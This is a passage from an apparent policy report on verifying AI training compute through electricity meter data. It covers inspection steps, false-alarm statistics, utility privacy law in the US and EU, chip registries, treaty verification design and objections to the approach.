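| Count chips or inspect | No explanation, or one that does not fit | Number and type of chips, condition of the meters | Right of entry, or the owner's consent |
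| Re-run declared work | Doubt about whether the declared work is genuine | Confirmation that the work ran as described | Power to demand code, data and saved copies of the model |
| Impose a penalty | Evidence of a breach from more than the meter | A fine, tighter monitoring or loss of hardware | An offence defined in law, and someone to judge it |

Before contacting the operator, the verifier should order the utility to preserve its fast recordings, which in Texas may last only 20 days.

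The operator might explain that the site also served customers, or that it held older chips. The verifier can check both claims against job logs and purchase records. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for clarification.

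If the explanation is not convincing, a chip count is the best next step. The declared run needed about 19,500 H100s, while 150 GWh would have powered about 45,000. If inspectors find only 20,000, the site used the electricity for something else, or one of the verifier's assumptions is wrong. If they find 45,000, the operator has to explain how it used the other 25,000.

To check the declared work, the verifier can re-run small parts of it. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training. The verifier picks random pairs of consecutive copies, repeats the training from the first copy, and checks that the result matches the second. Random differences between machines complicate the comparison, although Baker and colleagues report that in some experiments these were small relative to the signs of cheating. A successful re-run shows that the declared work is genuine, but it doesn't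 rule out other work at the site.

In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would let the verifier demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. Pausing 45,000 H100s would cost about $2.2 million a day at $2 per chip per hour, a price they use in a separate cost estimate. A regulator should therefore need much stronger evidence to demand a pause than to send a letter.

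Domestic regulators have only some of these powers. California's attorney general can demand documents and sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, but the law gives nobody a right to enter a data centre and doesn't forbid training above 10^26 FLOP. The state would have to show that a particular model crossed the threshold and that its developer then failed to meet a duty, such as publishing a transparency report, and it can't show either from an energy total. In Europe, the Commission can demand information from a model's developer, evaluate the model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, but the AI Act gives the Commission no general power to inspect the site where the model was trained.

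Much closer supervision has a precedent in nuclear power. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial plant. A legislature could give an AI regulator a narrower right to count chips at sites above a certain size.

### How often a flagged site would be in violation

The following figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how many operators would break the rules or how often a power-based test would raise false alarms at real sites. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 sites, 5 of which are breaking the rules. The test catches 95 percent of the violators and wrongly flags 1 percent of the compliant sites.

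Suppose 5 of 1,000 sites are in violation, and a test flags 95 percent of violators and 1 percent of compliant sites. It would flag about 5 violators (5 × 0.95 = 4.75) and about 10 compliant sites (995 × 0.01 = 9.95), so a flagged site would have a 32 percent chance of being in violation (4.75 ÷ 14.7). If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1 percent, the test would flag only about one compliant site, and the chance would rise to 83 percent.

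| Violators among 1,000 sites | False-alarm rate | Expected true alarms | Expected false alarms | Chance that a flagged site is in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 4.75 | 9.95 | 32% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 4.75 | 1.0 | 83% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.95 | 9.99 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.95 | 1.0 | 49% |

Catching more violators would barely make the test's flags more reliable. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate, even a test that caught all 5 violators would be right about only 33 percent of the sites it flagged. Work to improve the test should therefore start with reducing false alarms.

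If 32 percent of flagged sites are violators, a regulator that fined every flagged site would punish about two innocent operators for each guilty one. A flag would not meet even the usual civil standard, that the claim is more likely true than not. The 83 percent figure is above that standard, but it assumes that 5 sites in 1,000 are violators, and it falls to 49 percent if only one is. Courts are also reluctant to hold a defendant liable on statistics about a group without evidence about that defendant.

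The same flag is a good reason to send a letter or an inspector. Before the test, each site had a 0.5 percent chance of being in violation, so a flag makes a violation about 65 times as likely. The regulator would look at about 15 sites instead of 1,000.

A second check can help almost as much as a better meter. Suppose inspectors visit the 15 flagged sites, and their check catches 90 percent of violators and wrongly implicates 10 percent of compliant operators. About 4.3 violators and one compliant site would remain flagged, so each remaining site would have an 81 percent chance of being in violation. This is almost as good as cutting the original test's false-alarm rate tenfold, even though the inspectors' check is much less accurate than that test.

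The calculation works only if the two checks fail for different reasons. If a nightly batch job causes a false alarm in the power test, running the test again the next night will give the same false alarm. Counting the chips or checking the job logs would not repeat the error.

If the regulator ran the test every month and the errors were independent, it would get about 120 false alarms a year. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year on any one state's territory, so false alarms at a large country's sites could use up the whole allowance. The verifier would have to resolve most flags by letter.

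### Whether a utility may hand over the data

The United States has no general federal privacy law for a company's electricity records, so access depends mainly on state law. California's Public Utilities Code bars the state's investor-owned utilities from sharing a customer's consumption data with third parties without consent, with an exception for disclosures that state or federal law requires or permits. The attorney general could probably subpoena a named site's records under that exception.

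Federal courts have enforced similar demands. In *United States v. Golden Valley Electric Association* (2012), an appeals court ordered an Alaskan cooperative to give the Drug Enforcement Administration three customers' consumption records. The court added that a company's promise of confidentiality might sometimes justify resisting a subpoena. A data centre could try to use this argument if its utility contract promised confidentiality.

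Screening all customers is legally riskier than asking about one. Sacramento's public utility used to give the police data on customers across whole zip codes, and the police searched it for signs of cannabis growing. In November 2025 a California court ruled that these sweeps broke state privacy law, because the police had no prior suspicion and so were not conducting an investigation.

That case concerned households, but it suggests that the graded response needs two kinds of legal authority. A subpoena may be enough once the regulator suspects a particular site. The routine comparison that comes first should have its own statute, which could cover only sites above, say, 20 MW and exempt the readings from public-records requests. Without one, the regulator would have to find its suspects some other way. (EIA's survey could not fill the gap, because its proposed confidentiality terms forbid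 regulatory use.)

States also face a geographic obstacle, because a Californian subpoena does not automatically bind a utility in Texas, where a developer based in San Francisco may train its models. A federal law would be simpler, but California could avoid the problem by requiring developers to arrange for the utility to send the data, wherever the site is. A developer that rents its computing would need its landlord or cloud provider to agree, so the requirement would have to cover its rental contracts.

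In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation protects people rather than companies, so it is a limited obstacle to sharing a company's electricity data. The Electricity Directive requires network operators to keep commercially sensitive information confidential, but allows disclosure where another law requires it.

The AI Office has no clear legal way to get electricity records directly from a utility. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model, but not from the developer's electricity supplier. The EU's Data Act lets public bodies demand company data in cases of exceptional need, but excludes requests made to detect or investigate administrative offences. The best fix would be a short amendment extending Article 91 to utilities and data-centre owners. Even then, a request to a utility outside the EU would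 depend on its country's cooperation.

### Tracking chips or watching sites

Scher and Thiergart give three arguments for having a treaty body track AI chips from the factory rather than search for data centres.

The first is the risk that a state could split a large training run among clusters of about 5,000 chips. Many existing data centres could power a cluster of that size, and so could a naval reactor.

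Searching for data centres would also turn up many sites that have little to do with AI. In 2024, more than 80 percent of data-centre power went to other work. Some of those sites run classified government networks, and a state would resist letting foreign inspectors in. If inspectors would only be looking for AI chips, it makes sense to start with the chips.

Finally, chips are easier to track from manufacture onward because few companies can make them. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that a verifier would need to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips.

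These are good arguments for a chip registry, particularly under a treaty, but a registry would omit any chips missing from its sales records and declarations. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A registry based on official sales would miss those chips, but they use as much electricity as any others. At 1.53 kW each, even 100,000 of them would draw about 153 MW.

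Electricity data is useful because it is independent of the chip records. If the registry lists 20,000 H100s at a site that draws 69 MW, either at least one record is incomplete or the site is powering something else. Meter data also gives some evidence of whether the chips are running, which a registry of their locations cannot show. The two sources are less independent if one state controls both the utility and the registry.

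Scher and Thiergart accept that a treaty would benefit from both tracking chips and monitoring data centres, and that monitoring data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where the regulator faces less determined opposition. A regulator in California or Brussels could therefore start by monitoring large sites and add a chip registry later. For a treaty, the registry should come first, with electricity data used to check it.

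Other kinds of evidence fill different gaps. Satellite images can show a site under construction before it draws any power, but not what its computers do. Inspectors can count chips, but only at sites they already know about. Whistleblowers can reveal intent, which instruments cannot measure, and are useful even for small sites. Baker and colleagues point out that many kinds of staff could notice signs of a violation, including builders, maintenance workers and energy suppliers' employees. They judge whistleblower programmes to be nearly ready for use, but cannot say how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff and told each one very little.

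### Power monitoring in two treaty designs

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would use electricity data both to find sites and to monitor them. They rate power monitoring as a very useful way for international verifiers to find chips at sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but give it no role at smaller sites. They rate it only somewhat useful for a government searching its own territory, even for the largest sites, because mandatory reporting and sales records work better. They also suggest sending inspectors to other heavy electricity users, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has converted them into data centres.

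The draft's timetable calls for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents to be under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding everything above the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents could take two years. As a search method, electricity data would therefore be most useful at the very beginning, when the search is for large sites.

Once a site is under supervision, power readings would be one of several checks, alongside inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and re-running declared work. If the treaty's technical body decided that these checks could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or another approved method would continually verify that they stayed off.

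A meter works well for verifying that a site is powered off, because the verifier does not have to work out what the chips are computing. But the reading has to be very close to zero. If a 50 MW site still drew 1 percent of its normal power, that 0.5 MW could run about 330 H100s, which could perform 10^24 operations in 90 days, the draft's limit for a training run. Lighting and security systems could easily use that much power at a large site, so the verifier would need to meter the computing equipment separately or have inspectors disconnect it.

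A more serious weakness is that the draft requires consensus on the treaty's Executive Council before an inspection can go ahead. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters took as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. A treaty that used power data to trigger inspections would need a rule closer to that one.

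Baker and colleagues use electricity differently. One of the six largely independent ways they describe to verify an AI agreement relies on sensors outside the chips, such as power meters. The verifier would re-run samples of the declared work to confirm it, use the sensors to estimate the site's total computing, and check that this total matches the declared work.

They suggest three ways to do the accounting. The verifier could estimate operations from power, match the power pattern to the declared work, or compare the hours the chips were on with the hours the declared work needed. Counting hours looks the most practical because the energy per operation varies so widely. For that method, a meter on each server only has to show whether its chips were running.

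In the earlier example, 45,000 chips running for 90 days would provide 97 million chip-hours. The verifier would assume that the declared run was efficient, to avoid overlooking undeclared work. At 50 percent utilisation, the run's 6 × 10^25 operations would need 34 million chip-hours, leaving 63 million for the operator to explain.

The same assumption can make an honest operator look guilty. If the run had achieved 35 percent utilisation, it would have needed 48 million chip-hours. The verifier would treat 14 million of them as unexplained, enough for about 2.6 × 10^25 operations at the assumed efficiency. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a utilisation that operators can actually reach, and helping inefficient operators reach it. They expect that states could retrofit such sensors to existing chips, but warn that operators could probably get around them until research advances substantially.

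### Objections to using electricity data

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, D.C., argues that electricity use is not a policy problem unless it causes a specific harm, such as higher household bills or a less reliable grid. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, published in April 2026, warns that rules on total consumption would target the scale of AI rather than its effects. It also notes that a site's consumption does not show how much useful work the site does.

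This criticism is fair when applied to limits written in megawatts, but not to the use of electricity data as evidence. Tax authorities examine bank deposits without assuming deposits are harmful. A verifier would use meter readings to check a declaration that the law already requires for other reasons, and an operator with a large electricity bill and an accurate declaration would have done nothing wrong.

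As a remedy, ITIF wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy to develop standard measures of energy per unit of AI work, covering both training and inference. Published figures for common hardware would help a verifier estimate more accurately how much energy the declared work should have used. They would be less useful for catching a dishonest operator, who could choose an unusually efficient setup.

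Another objection is that utilities would become enforcement agents. A utility might have to report on its largest customer. Households might also fear that a system built for data centres would later include them, and the Sacramento programme gives that fear some basis.

Utilities should have as little to decide as possible. The law could require them to send readings for all sites above a fixed size and leave every judgement about AI to the regulator. Utilities would then have no discretion to use against a customer, or to be pressured into using in a customer's favour. A high cutoff in the statute would exclude households. Legislators should also protect utilities from lawsuits over data they hand over in good faith, as American law does for banks that report suspicious transactions.

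The third objection is that reporting could push operators towards on-site power. The incentive is probably weak, since a power plant costs far more than filing reports, and many developers are already building their own because they can't get a grid connection soon enough. But a rule that covered only grid electricity would reward them for it. The duty should instead apply to a site's total consumption, including metered on-site generation, so that operators couldn't reduce their reporting obligations by leaving the grid.
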